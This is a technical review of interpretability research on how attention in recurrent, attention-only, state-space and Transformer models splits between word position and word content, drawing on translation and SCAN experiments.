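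Both attention models got at least 98% of the output words right. The position-position term accounted for more than 77% of the score in each. Adding the terms that pair the decoder's position component with the encoder's input component and remainder brought the total to more than 87% of the highest scores. All three terms use the decoder's position component, so together they amount to

$$a_{st} \approx \mu^D_s\cdot h^E_t$$

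The decoder contributes little to the attention weights beyond its step number, and the word it has just produced has little effect. The weights still vary from phrase to phrase, but mainly because the source words vary.

A constant added to every score could inflate these shares, so the heatmaps are better evidence. The position-position term alone produced an approximately diagonal heatmap.

Individual words adjust this diagonal. The word "and" has no output of its own, and its part of the encoder state has a negative dot product with the decoder's position component, which lowers its score. In "run left", the first action is LTURN, so the decoder must attend to the second word, "left", at the first step. Aitken and colleagues found that the dot product for "left" is negative when the input and output positions are equal but larger when "left" is ahead of the output step.

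As in word substitution, the readout vectors and input components form a dictionary. The readout vector for RUN has its largest dot product with the input component for "run", and no readout vector has its largest dot product with the component for "and" or "twice".

### How position keeps up with skipped words

Each "and" moves the later input words one position further ahead of their outputs. If Aitken and colleagues drew the 90 short commands with equal probability, as they describe, nine out of ten contain an "and". The gap then grows by about one position for every four or five output words, counting the full stops. At the tenth output word, a decoder that attended only to the tenth input word would be about two positions behind.

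The models correct for this in the position-position term. In word substitution, that term is always highest when the input and output positions are equal. With the SCAN commands, its peak moves further ahead in the input as the phrase goes on, closely following the average offset that Aitken and colleagues calculated from the training data. Because the term is the same for every phrase, it can only learn the typical offset. When a phrase has unusually many or few "and"s, the terms that depend on words must account for the difference.

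### English to French

For translation, Aitken and colleagues used ParaCrawl, a collection of parallel texts from the web with more than 31 million English-French sentence pairs. They limited the sentences to 15 tokens. They trained the models for 30,000 steps with 64 pairs each, or about 1.9 million pairs, so training used only a small part of the collection.

Attention is mostly near the diagonal of the heatmaps, since English and French have similar word order. The position components of the encoder and decoder again follow similar paths, but the position-position term alone gives a much less diagonal heatmap than it does for the SCAN commands. None of the nine terms dominates. Position matters most at the start of the sentence, where the diagonal is clearest. In the recurrent model with attention, the position-position term is still the largest at early output steps.

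This fits the way word positions diverge between a sentence and its translation. The first French word usually corresponds to a word near the start of the English sentence, but each reordering, and each English word that needs two French ones, makes later positions harder to predict. The French sentences in the data were on average about 20% longer, so the tenth English word corresponds roughly to the twelfth French word. The peak of the position-position term therefore shifts, this time towards earlier input positions. The peak also broadens later in the sentence, so other terms can more easily move attention away from the typical position.

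The dictionary also appears in translation. The readout vectors for "le", "la" and "les" all have their largest dot product with the input component for "the", and the right choice among the three depends on the noun. In the attention-only model, the state at "the" contains nothing about the noun, and the readout receives only the context vector. The model can therefore get the noun's gender or number directly only by placing some attention on the noun.

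Aitken and colleagues' accuracy figures for word substitution and the SCAN commands show that the models had learned those tasks. For translation, they report no BLEU score or other measure of quality, so the mixed contributions of the nine terms may come from a model that translates poorly.

### How much of a word's variation is position

The same contrast appears in the encoder states. For a given input word, Aitken and colleagues measured how much the variance across all its states fell after they subtracted the position component.

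| Model | SCAN commands | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent with attention | 90% | 8% |
| Attention-only | 95% | 25% |

In the SCAN commands, most of the difference between two occurrences of "run" comes from their positions, and position affects other words in about the same way. In translation, subtracting the average effect of position removes only a small part of the difference between occurrences of the same word. Aitken and colleagues take this as a sign of more complicated dynamics.

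In the attention-only model, two encoder states for the same word can differ only because of position, yet subtracting the position component removes just 25% of their variance. Most of the rest must come from position affecting different words differently. The position averages also reflect which words usually appear at each position, so subtracting them can introduce new variation.

Position can thus have a large influence even when the position component is small. In translation, it is therefore unsafe to attribute everything outside the position-position term to content alone.

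### When one heatmap fits every input

Aitken and colleagues draw a general rule from these tasks. The better the average attention matrix (the heatmap averaged over many inputs) matches the matrix for a randomly chosen input, the larger the role of the position components relative to the input components.

Part of this follows from the algebra. The position-position term alone can produce only one heatmap, so if the correct heatmap varies between inputs, another term must account for the variation. When one heatmap works for every input, a model could still use content or pass information along through recurrence, but the experiments show that trained models mostly rely on position.

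Attention by position is a convenient solution to word substitution, but not the only one. When Aitken and colleagues used LSTM cells, a common type of recurrent unit, attention for the first few outputs went to the last encoder state instead of following the diagonal. Recurrent networks can also handle commands of this kind without attention. In Lake and Baroni's experiments, the best network on a random split of SCAN had no attention and got 99.8% of the test commands right.

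The rule is also qualitative. Aitken and colleagues do not measure how closely the average heatmap matches individual ones, or how that match relates to the share of the position term. They also state in their published checklist that they do not report error bars, for instance across training runs with different random starting points, so it is hard to tell how much the shares would vary between runs.

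The amount of training data may matter as well. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) analysed a single self-attention layer simple enough to solve mathematically. Its task was to imitate a target that combined tokens partly by position and partly by content. They worked out which weights would minimise the training loss as the size of the word vectors and the number of training examples grew in a fixed ratio. The best solution attended by position when there were few examples per dimension, and by content once that ratio passed a threshold.

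The same task can favour different mechanisms depending on how much training data is available. Cui and colleagues also describe a counting task with several solutions, each a local minimum of the loss where training could settle. Their main result concerns random vectors and self-attention within one sequence, and it identifies the best solution, which training may not always find. It doesn't predict where a translation model would switch between mechanisms. But Aitken and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data, so their experiments cannot separate its effect from that of the task.

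### From one head to a small Transformer

The models in all five tasks have a single attention head and no self-attention. Aitken and colleagues tried learned query, key and value matrices on word substitution and the SCAN commands, and got very similar results. They did not test models with several heads, where some heads could follow position and others could respond to particular words. Their phrases were at most about 20 words long, and in translation the influence of position was already fading within 15 words.

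Most of their evidence comes from measuring components of a trained model without changing them. The exception is setting the decoder's inputs to zero, which shows that the attention-only model can do word substitution without knowing its previous outputs. They did not test whether accuracy falls when the position component is removed from the scores, or holds when only that component is kept. The results would be easy to guess from the heatmaps for word substitution, but much harder for translation, where several terms contribute.

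Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, have since run tests of this kind on a related task. They studied a small encoder-decoder Transformer with two layers on each side and eight heads per layer. Each input contains a question and examples that define its symbols. If the examples define A as red and B as blue, and show that S swaps the two items around it, the answer to "B S A" is "red blue". The model got 98% of the test questions right, although each one used a combination of definitions that had not appeared in training.

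The cross-attention head that contributes most to the output finds the next colour by matching position numbers. The first colour in the answer belongs to the third symbol in the question, which the decoder can compute from the example of S, so the head's query encodes the number three. Encoder self-attention has already attached the same number to "red", because A is third in the question, and so the head attends to "red". For the first three output tokens, the head's highest weight was on the correct next token more than 90% of the time. Its output for each colour also aligns with the readout vector for that colour, much like the dictionary in the simpler models.

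The position number here is A's position in the question, not the position of "red". Self-attention copies it to the colour that A stands for. Splitting these encoder states into position and word components would leave the number mostly in the remainder, because it changes with the question even when "red" stays in the same place. A head can therefore match by position even though the position component of the word it attends to explains little of the score.

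To check that the model uses these numbers, Tang and colleagues disabled the encoder heads that pass them along. Without the heads that copy a symbol's number from the question to the examples, the number disappeared from the output of the heads that link symbols to colours. Disabling those linking heads disrupted the numbers in the keys that the output head uses. The researchers also predictably steered the model's answers by editing its internal activations.

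## Recurrent and feed-forward networks compared

The two attention models that Aitken and colleagues trained produce similar diagonal heatmaps for word substitution, although only the recurrent model passes information from word to word. The recurrent model has no position codes, so it has to track position through its step-to-step updates. The attention-only model relies on position codes added to its inputs. This difference has little visible effect when each output word depends on a single input word. When an output depends on two words, the recurrent model can combine them in one hidden state, while the attention-only model has to locate the right word through attention.

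### Two sources of position

The position codes give the attention-only model most of a diagonal before training starts. Aitken and colleagues used the sines and cosines of the original Transformer, with an adjustable time scale $\tau$ in place of 10,000, and the same codes in the encoder and the decoder. Since $\sin a\sin b+\cos a\cos b=\cos(a-b)$, the dot product of the codes for output position $s$ and input position $t$ is

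$$p_s\cdot p_t=\sum_{k=0}^{d/2-1}\cos\left(\frac{s-t}{\tau^{2k/d}}\right)$$

This value depends only on the distance between the positions and is highest when they are equal. For word substitution, $d$ and $\tau$ were both 50. A neighbouring position then gets 93% of the maximum, and a position five steps away gets 38%. Training has to preserve this pattern through the function $F$ and make the peak sharp enough for the softmax.

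The recurrent model starts without any such pattern. Its update changes the hidden state even without an input word, because $F$ contains learned weights on the previous state and constant bias terms. Repeated updates therefore move the state along a path, and a point on that path can represent a position. The encoder and decoder are separate networks, so training has to make their paths match.

### Running the networks without words

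When Aitken and colleagues ran the trained networks with zeros in place of the words, the encoder states became

$$h^{0}_t=F(h^{0}_{t-1},0)\quad\text{(recurrent)},\qquad h^{0}_t=F(0,p_t)\quad\text{(attention-only)}$$

and the decoder states followed the same pattern. The table gives their average distances from the position components, as a fraction of the vectors' length, with the SCAN commands added to the earlier figures for word substitution.

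| Model | Task | Encoder distance | Decoder distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent with attention | Word substitution | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Attention-only | Word substitution | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Recurrent with attention | SCAN commands | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Attention-only | SCAN commands | 0.11 | 0.15 |

For two vectors of equal length, a distance of 0.07 corresponds to an angle of 4 degrees, and 0.19 to 11 degrees. Neighbours on a circle of 20 positions are 18 degrees apart, so by that standard the states without words stay within one step of the right position in word substitution. Recurrence or the position codes must therefore produce most of the position component.

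The distances would not be zero even if the networks separated position and word perfectly. A position component is an average over real inputs, so it includes the effect of the average word, and the average word is not a vector of zeros. In the SCAN data, every phrase opens with a verb, so the first position component contains whatever the states for "run", "walk" and "jump" have in common. This may partly explain why three of the four distances are larger for SCAN.

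Similar states do not guarantee similar performance. The evidence on performance is that the attention-only decoder still substitutes words perfectly without its own inputs. Its states are then just $F(0,p_s)$, a fixed list with one vector for each output position. Aitken and colleagues don't report the same check for the recurrent decoder or for the SCAN commands, where it would be harder to pass.

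### "Run twice" in the two models

The command "run twice" should produce RUN RUN. The second RUN lines up with "twice", but "twice" alone doesn't determine the output, since it could also follow "walk" or "jump". Translation into French has the same problem, since "run" becomes "courons" after "we" and "courent" after "they".

In the recurrent model, the state at "twice" comes after the state at "run" and can include information about it. When Aitken and colleagues subtracted the position components and plotted the states at "twice", the states formed three clusters, one for each preceding verb. Each cluster was close to the states of that verb:

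$$\chi^E_{\text{twice}}+\Delta h^E_t\approx\chi^E_{\text{verb}}+\Delta h^E_{t-1}$$

The encoder therefore represents "run twice" almost as if it were "run run", and the model can then proceed as in word substitution. At the second output step, the decoder attends to the second position, the state there points in the same direction as the readout vector for RUN, and the model outputs RUN. The input component of "twice" is an average over all three verbs, so the information about which verb came before it must be in the remainder.

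In the attention-only model, all the states at "twice" fall into one cluster whatever the verb, so attending to "twice" gives the decoder no information about which action to repeat. The model instead attends to the verb just before it. At output step $s$, the position-position term is largest at input position $s$ and second largest at $s-1$. When "twice" is at position $s$, its state minus the position component has a negative dot product with the decoder's position component. This lowers the score at $s$ enough that the verb at $s-1$ has the highest score.

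Invented numbers show the effect for the second output of "run twice . jump".

| | run | twice | . | jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-position term | 8 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Effect of the input word | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention score | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Attention weight | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Without the −6, "twice" would have a weight of 0.87 and "run" 0.12. The score of "run" is 8 either way, so its weight rises with the −6 only because the softmax divides by a smaller total. The mechanism selects whatever stands just before "twice", so the decoder needs no information about which verb to select, or even about whether the previous word was a verb.

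Aitken and colleagues measured these terms on phrases whose inputs and outputs had the same length, so that the gap between "twice" and the repeated action stayed constant. They saw the same qualitative pattern in other phrases, where an earlier "and" can change that gap.

The two models' heatmaps look different as a result. In the recurrent model, consecutive output words tend to attend to the same state, at the end of a command. This works well for "run twice" because both outputs are the same. For "run left", the outputs are LTURN and RUN. If both steps put all their weight on "left", their context vectors would be identical, and only the decoder state could distinguish the two outputs. But Aitken and colleagues found that in the SCAN model the context vector separates the two top-scoring output words by several times as much as the decoder state does, so the fainter squares in the heatmap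 probably matter too.

### The recurrent network without attention

Without attention, the encoder's last state has to contain every word and its position. Even a three-word vocabulary allows about 14 million different 15-word phrases.

Aitken and colleagues found that the encoder states form a tree. All phrases begin at the same state, each new word leads to a different branch, and each complete phrase ends at its own leaf. In the trained network's decoder, the paths of different phrases stayed separate, although the decoder could have reversed the encoder's branching by merging them. For example, two phrases that differ only in their first word require the same outputs after the first step, so their paths could have merged there.

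The tree accounts for this model's large remainders, since the state after five words reflects all five, but only the fifth has an input component. The model never takes a dot product between the encoder's and decoder's position components, so there is no reason for them to match. Instead, the position components of successive steps lie close together, and the encoder's last one is next to the decoder's first.

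Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, examined how such a state can hold a sequence. They trained networks of gated recurrent units (GRUs), which Aitken and colleagues also used in their main experiments, to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. Then they edited the state between input and output to see whether they could change chosen tokens without disturbing the others.

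Large networks gave each position its own set of dimensions. Swapping these sets between two sequences produced the intended output 91% of the time with 512 units and essentially always with 1,024. The same edit never worked in networks with 64 units, which distinguished positions by the length of each token's vector. For example, a network might store the first token's vector at full length, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth. The readout picks the token with the longest vector. The decoder then takes that token as its next input and subtracts its vector from the state, which leaves the second token's vector as the longest. Edits based on this account worked 87% of the time.

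In networks with 128 units, the number in Aitken and colleagues' recurrent models, edits by size worked 89% of the time and edits to separate dimensions only 1%. Aitken and colleagues used longer phrases and a much smaller vocabulary, so their network may have found another solution. If it did store words by size, the split would be especially uninformative, because the newest word would be the smallest part of the state.

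The decoder's own outputs also have a different role in such a network. Csordás and colleagues trained a separate decoder on the final states of the 64-unit networks, and it could recover the sequences only when it received its previous outputs as inputs. The attention-only decoder could perform word substitution without those inputs because attention supplied each word directly.

### LSTMs that attend to the last word

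A recurrent model with attention can pass information through its recurrent state or through attention. Aitken and colleagues trained an LSTM, whose cells carry a second memory vector from step to step, on word substitution. For the first few outputs, the model attended to the encoder's last state, yet it got 100% of the test words right.

The last input word cannot determine the first output word, as a literal reading of that heatmap would suggest, because the words were drawn independently and the last one contains no information about the first. The network must have carried the first few words through to the end of the encoder. Consistent with this, the hidden states were less tightly clustered around their input components than in the GRU model, much as in the network without attention.

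The decoder also starts from the encoder's last state, so the heatmap can't show whether the first few words reached the readout through the context vector or the decoder state. Changing the attention weights at those steps would help distinguish the two, but Aitken and colleagues did not try it. The attention-only version with LSTM cells could not pass information through the decoder state this way, and its attention was diagonal as usual.

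### Other cells, queries and feed-forward layers

The recurrent cell inside the attention-only model still contains gates, which multiply parts of the state by learned values between 0 and 1. To rule out that its behaviour depended on them, Aitken and colleagues replaced the cell with an ordinary layer:

$$h_t=\tanh\left(W(x_t+p_t)+b\right)$$

It reached 100% word accuracy on substitution and 98.8% on the SCAN commands. Again, the position components of the encoder and decoder followed matching paths, and the readout vectors formed a dictionary with the input components. A simpler gated cell, the UGRNN, gave similar results for both attention models on word substitution.

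In the models with learned queries, keys and values, the position components matched after multiplication by the query and key matrices, and the input components lined up with the readout vectors after multiplication by the value matrix. The position-position term still dominated the scores on both artificial tasks. The same analysis can therefore be applied in principle to each head of a Transformer, although it would not show what self-attention had already moved between positions.

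The comparison between the two main models is not tightly controlled. On the artificial tasks, the attention-only model had 256 entries in its hidden states, twice as many as the recurrent model. Aitken and colleagues also set the time scale of its position codes to suit the length of the phrases, which improved performance. These choices would affect a judgment of which model learns better, but they are unlikely to explain why the models treat "twice" differently, since a feed-forward encoder without self-attention cannot include the preceding verb in its encoding of "twice", whatever its size.

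### Reading heatmaps when states contain several words

A heatmap shows how much weight each hidden state receives. To see how far this can be from the contribution of each word, take a linear recurrent encoder with $h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t$, starting from zero. Each state is then a sum over all the words so far, and the context vector becomes

$$c_s=\sum_j\left(\sum_{t\ge j}\alpha_{st}A^{t-j}\right)Bx_j$$

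The factor in brackets determines how much word $j$ contributes, and it includes the attention weights on all later positions. If $A$ halves the previous state at every step and the third of three words gets all the attention, the heatmap shows weights of 0, 0 and 1, but the words enter the context vector with factors of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Gates can make the difference larger, as in the state at "twice", which is mostly about the verb.

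Self-attention in a Transformer's encoder also mixes information from different words. In speech recognition, *Aligner-Encoders* (2025) describes a 17-layer encoder whose self-attention matches audio to text before the decoder receives anything. A feed-forward network therefore keeps each word's information in its own position only if it has no self-attention, like the attention-only model.

Researchers still often read cross-attention as if each encoder state described one word. *Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models and Transformer-Based Machine Translation for English-Tamil* (2026) plots the cross-attention of mBART, a multilingual Transformer, finds most weight at the beginning and end of the source sentence, and concludes that the model relies on global context and boundary information. This is possible because the boundary states may summarise the sentence, but the weights alone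 cannot show what those states contain or whether the translation depends on them.

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers multiple-choice questions. One attention head condenses each answer option into the line break that follows it. A head in the next layer then attends to the line breaks, with the highest weight on the one after the correct option. A heatmap of this second head would suggest that the answer depends on a blank character. In a version of the model with its later layers removed, disabling either head cut accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the level of random guessing among four options.

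### State-space models

Recurrence has returned in state-space models, whose layers update a fixed-size state with a linear recurrence. Like the older recurrent networks, they get information about position from the recurrence, as *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) notes. In Mamba, the best known of these models, the coefficients of the update depend on the current input.

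Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, compared small models on a recall task. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the model should answer 3, the value that followed the earlier C. The researchers replaced that earlier C with another letter, then restored the original hidden state at one position after the first layer. The table gives the probability of the right answer for the largest models.

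| Condition | Attention | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 100% | 90.3% |
| Earlier C replaced | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| State restored at the 3 | 100% | 5.4% |
| State restored at the final C | 4.3% | 90.3% |

In the attention model, the first layer has copied the C into the state at 3, so the second layer can find the 3 by matching the final C with that copy. The match depends on the content of the neighbouring token rather than on the 3 itself. In Mamba, the state at the final C already contains the answer after one layer. Mamba still has to link each letter to its number, which it does with a short convolution that blends each token with the few before it. Without the convolution, it failed to learn the task.

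Bick and colleagues reached a different conclusion after finding the same two-step mechanism in pretrained Transformers and state-space models. They attribute the disagreement to Arora and colleagues' use of networks with at most three layers, trained on artificial data. The mechanism a model learns may therefore depend on its depth and training as well as its architecture. Both studies concern models that process a single sequence, so neither directly tests cross-attention between an encoder and a decoder.

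Mamba has no attention weights, but its recurrence can be expanded into a sum like the one above, which gives an implicit attention matrix. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) found that this matrix is a poor guide to individual words, partly because the short convolution has already blended neighbouring tokens. Their method separates each token's contribution. For a small Mamba model that translates German into English, it reduced the alignment error rate from 0.84 to 0.46, using the best layer for each method. Agreement with human alignments does not prove that a method is faithful. Their copying task is a better test because each output token has a known source. On this task, average precision (1 if the method ranks all the correct links first) rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for Mamba-2, the newer version.

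There is some theoretical reason to combine the two designs. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, show that state-space models need less memory when a task requires assembling information by position. For finding information by content, softmax attention can be exponentially narrower than one common kind of state-space model. Bick and colleagues found a similar division of labour in trained hybrids, where the few attention layers handle reading from the condensed states.

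In *How Effective are State Space Models for Machine Translation?* (2024), a Mamba model with just two attention layers also outperformed both plain Mamba and Transformers for almost all language pairs. Heatmaps of such attention layers have the same limitation as heatmaps of older recurrent models, because any Mamba layers below them have already mixed earlier words into each state.

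## Position and content in Transformers

A full Transformer adds self-attention and many more heads to the simple models that Aitken and colleagues studied, so their findings may not hold for all of its attention weights. Training a translation model with weights that depend only on position can test which weights need to depend on words. If the translations stay as good, the weights that were replaced did not need to depend on words.

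### Fixed patterns in the encoder

*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) builds on earlier analyses of trained translation models, which found that many self-attention heads attend to a neighbouring token. These positional heads remain important after researchers prune most of the others. A few heads instead connect words in a grammatical relation or pick out the rarest word in the sentence.

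Raganato and colleagues replaced seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer with fixed patterns and let the model learn the eighth. Three patterns put all their weight on the current, previous or next token. Two cover the context further to the left and to the right, and two lean towards the start and the end of the sentence. For the left-hand context, with positions counted from 0, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j\le i-2$ is

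$$\frac{(j+1)^3}{\sum_{k=0}^{i-2}(k+1)^3}$$

At position 5, for example, the tokens at positions 0 to 3 receive weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64. The decoder's self-attention and the cross-attention were still learned. The patterns were in place from the start of training, so the rest of the network could adapt to them.

| Direction | Training sentences | Eight learned heads | Seven fixed, one learned | One learned head only |
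|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | 25.03 |
| German to English | 159,000 | 30.86 | 32.95 | 30.22 |
| German to English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.17 |
| English to German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 | 23.87 |
| German to English | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 33.50 | 32.91 |
| English to German | 11.5 million | 26.75 | 26.52 | 26.26 |

The fixed patterns lowered scores by at most 0.6 BLEU with millions of training sentences and raised them by up to 3 BLEU with little data. Models that used them also scored higher than a model with a single learned head, so the seven fixed heads do contribute. When Raganato and colleagues fixed the eighth head on the last token, the scores with 2.9 million sentences changed by 0.05 BLEU or less, which showed that this head was unnecessary.

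Some patterns were more useful than others. Disabling the previous-word head after training lowered the two scores at 2.9 million sentences by about 3 BLEU, but disabling the current-word head made almost no difference. The learned head mattered more when the decoder was shallow. Without it, the scores fell by 0.6 and 0.8 BLEU with six decoder layers, but by 2.2 and 4.1 with one.

The learned head also helped with ambiguous German words. In a test where the model had to prefer the right English translation over a wrong one, disabling that head reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 81.6% with six decoder layers and from 79.3% to 76.1% with one. The clue to a word's meaning can be anywhere in the sentence, so a head that can attend by content has an advantage. But the model had been trained with that head, so a model trained without it might lose less accuracy.

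### Fixed patterns in cross-attention

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) went further and fixed the weights in every part of the model. The weights in each self-attention head follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one position. A head centred on the current token gives it a weight of 0.40, each neighbour 0.24 and each token two positions away 0.054. Encoder heads are centred on the previous or next token, and decoder heads on the previous or current token. This removes the queries and keys, but the model still learns the values, so what each head passes on still depends on the words.

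Cross-attention needs a rule for matching positions in sentences of different lengths. You et al. divided the average source length by the average target length to get a ratio $\gamma$, and centred the weights for target position $i$ near source position $\gamma i$. For English to French the ratio is about 0.9, so the weights for the tenth French token are centred near the ninth English token. For English to Japanese it is about 1.4, so the weights for the tenth Japanese token are centred near the fourteenth English token.

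| Direction | Training sentences | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | All attention fixed | One learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 197,000 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| German to English | 197,000 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| English to Japanese | 223,000 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Japanese to English | 223,000 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
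| English to Romanian | 612,000 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Romanian to English | 612,000 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| English to German | 4.5 million | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English to French | 10.5 million | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Fixing all the self-attention changed BLEU by between +0.4 and −1.2. Fixing the cross-attention as well brought the total loss to between 4.7 and 10.3 BLEU. In the last column's model, only one head can respond to words, a learned cross-attention head in the final decoder layer. That head recovered much of the loss, but only 1.5 to 1.8 BLEU on the two largest datasets.

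The losses broadly fit the rule Aitken and colleagues drew from their five tasks, that position matters most when one heatmap works for every input. The fully fixed model lost only 12% of its score when translating English to French, but nearly half between English and Japanese, whose word orders differ greatly. Word order cannot be the whole explanation, because the model's loss on English to German was 30% with the small dataset and 19% with the large one, for which You and colleagues also used a larger model.

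You and colleagues did not test fixed cross-attention together with learned self-attention, so their comparison does not fully isolate the effect of fixing cross-attention. Self-attention can move information between positions before cross-attention uses it, as the speech encoder in *Aligner-Encoders* does when it aligns audio with text. A learned encoder might therefore have moved each word's information to the position that the fixed cross-attention attends to. The experiment does show that translation gets worse when no attention weights depend on the words, and that one cross-attention head whose weights do depend on them recovers much of the loss.

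The fixed cross-attention was also a crude version of attention by position. Its width was the same throughout the sentence, but the position-position term that Aitken and colleagues measured for English to French became broader at later positions. Using weights copied from a trained model's average heatmap would be a fairer test of how well position alone can work.

### The limits of fixed self-attention

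Self-attention can work with fixed weights, but the model still needs some exchange of information between neighbouring tokens. When You and colleagues removed self-attention and kept the learned cross-attention, the English-to-Romanian score fell from 33.0 to 27.0 BLEU. Translation quality also depends on the attention pattern. On the small English-to-German dataset, a model whose self-attention heads all attended one token to the left scored 27.4 BLEU, against 30.3 for the best mixture of directions.

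Other parts of the network make up for some of the lost flexibility. In English-to-Romanian models with four encoder and four decoder layers, removing the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, lowered BLEU by 1.8 points for the ordinary model and by 3.2 points for the model with fixed self-attention. The good BLEU scores therefore show that a network can learn to translate about as well without learned self-attention, but not that learned self-attention does nothing in an ordinary Transformer.

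BLEU can also hide particular errors. You et al. tested whether the English-to-German models gave a correct translation a higher probability than the same translation with one deliberate mistake.

| Mistake | All learned | Self-attention fixed | All fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb does not agree with its subject | 87.5% | 85.8% | 82.5% |
| "Nicht" ("not") missing | 94.0% | 91.4% | 83.2% |
| "Kein" ("no") wrongly inserted | 94.8% | 96.7% | 98.7% |

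On subject-verb agreement, the models with fixed attention weights fell further behind as the subject and verb got farther apart. Raganato and colleagues found no such difference on the same kind of test with six decoder layers, but their decoder's self-attention was still learned. The better results on inserted negation have no clear explanation.

As sentences got longer, the gap between learned and fixed self-attention stayed roughly constant, but the fully fixed model fell further behind. This would be expected if cross-attention has to correct for reorderings. Reorderings also weakened the influence of position later in Aitken and colleagues' English-French sentences.

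### Position and context in trained models

Models can work with fixed attention weights and still use content when they learn the weights themselves. Song and Zhong used their position and context vectors to look for positional and content information in ordinary trained Transformers.

The position vectors followed a smooth curve, often a spiral, and took up only about 8 to 13 dimensions of the hidden state. The curve resembles the circular paths in Aitken and colleagues' models. It also persisted on input unlike the training text. BLOOM, a multilingual language model, still produced it for random tokens, much as the small networks kept their position components when their inputs were zeros.

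Song and Zhong also reported that position and context vectors are nearly orthogonal, or at right angles. Cosine similarity measures how close they are to orthogonal, with 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same direction. If the query and key matrices preserve the right angle, the products between one token's position and another's context are zero. The attention score is then the sum of how well the positions match and how well the contents match.

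| Model | Relative size of position vectors | Similarity of position and context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.84 | 0.051 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.046 |
| BLOOM | 0.30 | 0.158 |
| Llama 2 | 0.14 | 0.190 |

These figures are averages over each model's layers, for web text. The relative size compares the strongest direction among the position vectors with the strongest among all the states, so it is not a share of the variance. Song and Zhong put the similarity of random vectors at about 0.1. GPT-2 and BERT are clearly below that, but BLOOM and Llama 2 are above it, and Llama 2 reached 0.316 on Wikipedia text. The values also varied widely across the layers of these two models. Near-orthogonality is therefore well supported for the older models and doubtful for the newer ones.

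The difference may come from where the models introduce position information. GPT-2 and BERT add position codes to the word vectors, so their hidden states contain position information. BLOOM and Llama 2 introduce it when they compute attention scores. A small position vector in Llama 2 therefore does not show that the model's attention depends little on position.

Orthogonal hidden states are also not enough by themselves, since the query and key matrices could mix position with context again. For many heads in GPT-2, Song and Zhong found that the combined matrix $W$ was approximately

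$$W \approx VLV^\top + D$$

where $V$ contains the main directions of the position vectors, $L$ is a small matrix that compares positions along them, and $D$ is diagonal. If every diagonal entry were the same, the cross terms would vanish exactly. Song and Zhong present this as a heuristic, and they saw the pattern after setting small entries of the matrix to zero.

The decomposed heatmaps also show that some heads rely mainly on position and others on content. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position scores peaked at the token's own position for over 80% of positions. Nearby tokens also score highly in these heads because the position vectors change smoothly. Content dominated in induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. After "A B … A", such a head attends to B. It matches the tokens rather than using a fixed distance, so it can locate B wherever the earlier pair appears.

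The Transformer architecture does not guarantee smooth position vectors. Song and Zhong trained a small Transformer to add numbers, and its position scores split into sharply separated blocks. The model got more than 99% of sums right at the lengths it had trained on, but on average less than 20% for numbers with fewer than five digits.

GPT-2, BLOOM and Llama 2 have only a decoder, and BERT has only an encoder. Their self-attention resembles the self-attention in the corresponding part of a translation model. None of them has cross-attention, so these measurements are evidence about cross-attention only by analogy.

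### How position spreads from the first tokens

A decoder can develop position information even without position codes. Its first token can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and so on, which gives the early positions different averages. Dong and colleagues traced position information through the layers of TinyLlama versions they had trained further with different position encodings. After one layer, roughly the first four tokens had distinct position vectors, while later tokens had similar ones. By the seventh layer, every position had a distinct vector.

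To test whether later tokens got their position information from the first few, Dong and colleagues removed parts of the states at positions 1 to 4 before attention passed them on. In the model without position codes, subtracting the position vectors there changed the vectors after position 256 so much that their similarity to the originals was −0.18. Removing the content of the same four tokens left the similarity above 0.99. Removing position from tokens 4 to 256 also had a small effect, with a similarity of 0.91.

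The effect on the model's predictions was just as uneven. Removing the position vectors from the first four tokens raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, from 7.6 to over 1,000. Removing them from tokens 4 to 256 raised it only to 13.4. In a version with rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to position, subtracting the whole position vector from the first four tokens raised perplexity from 6.1 to 12.3, while leaving the mean in place and subtracting the rest raised it to over 1,000. Since the smaller subtraction raised perplexity more, part of the effect probably comes from states unlike those in training.

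Position vectors also affect how attention falls off with distance. When Dong and colleagues removed them from the queries and keys, the model without position codes no longer gave lower scores to more distant tokens. The scores in the rotary version also became more even, although the rotations remained.

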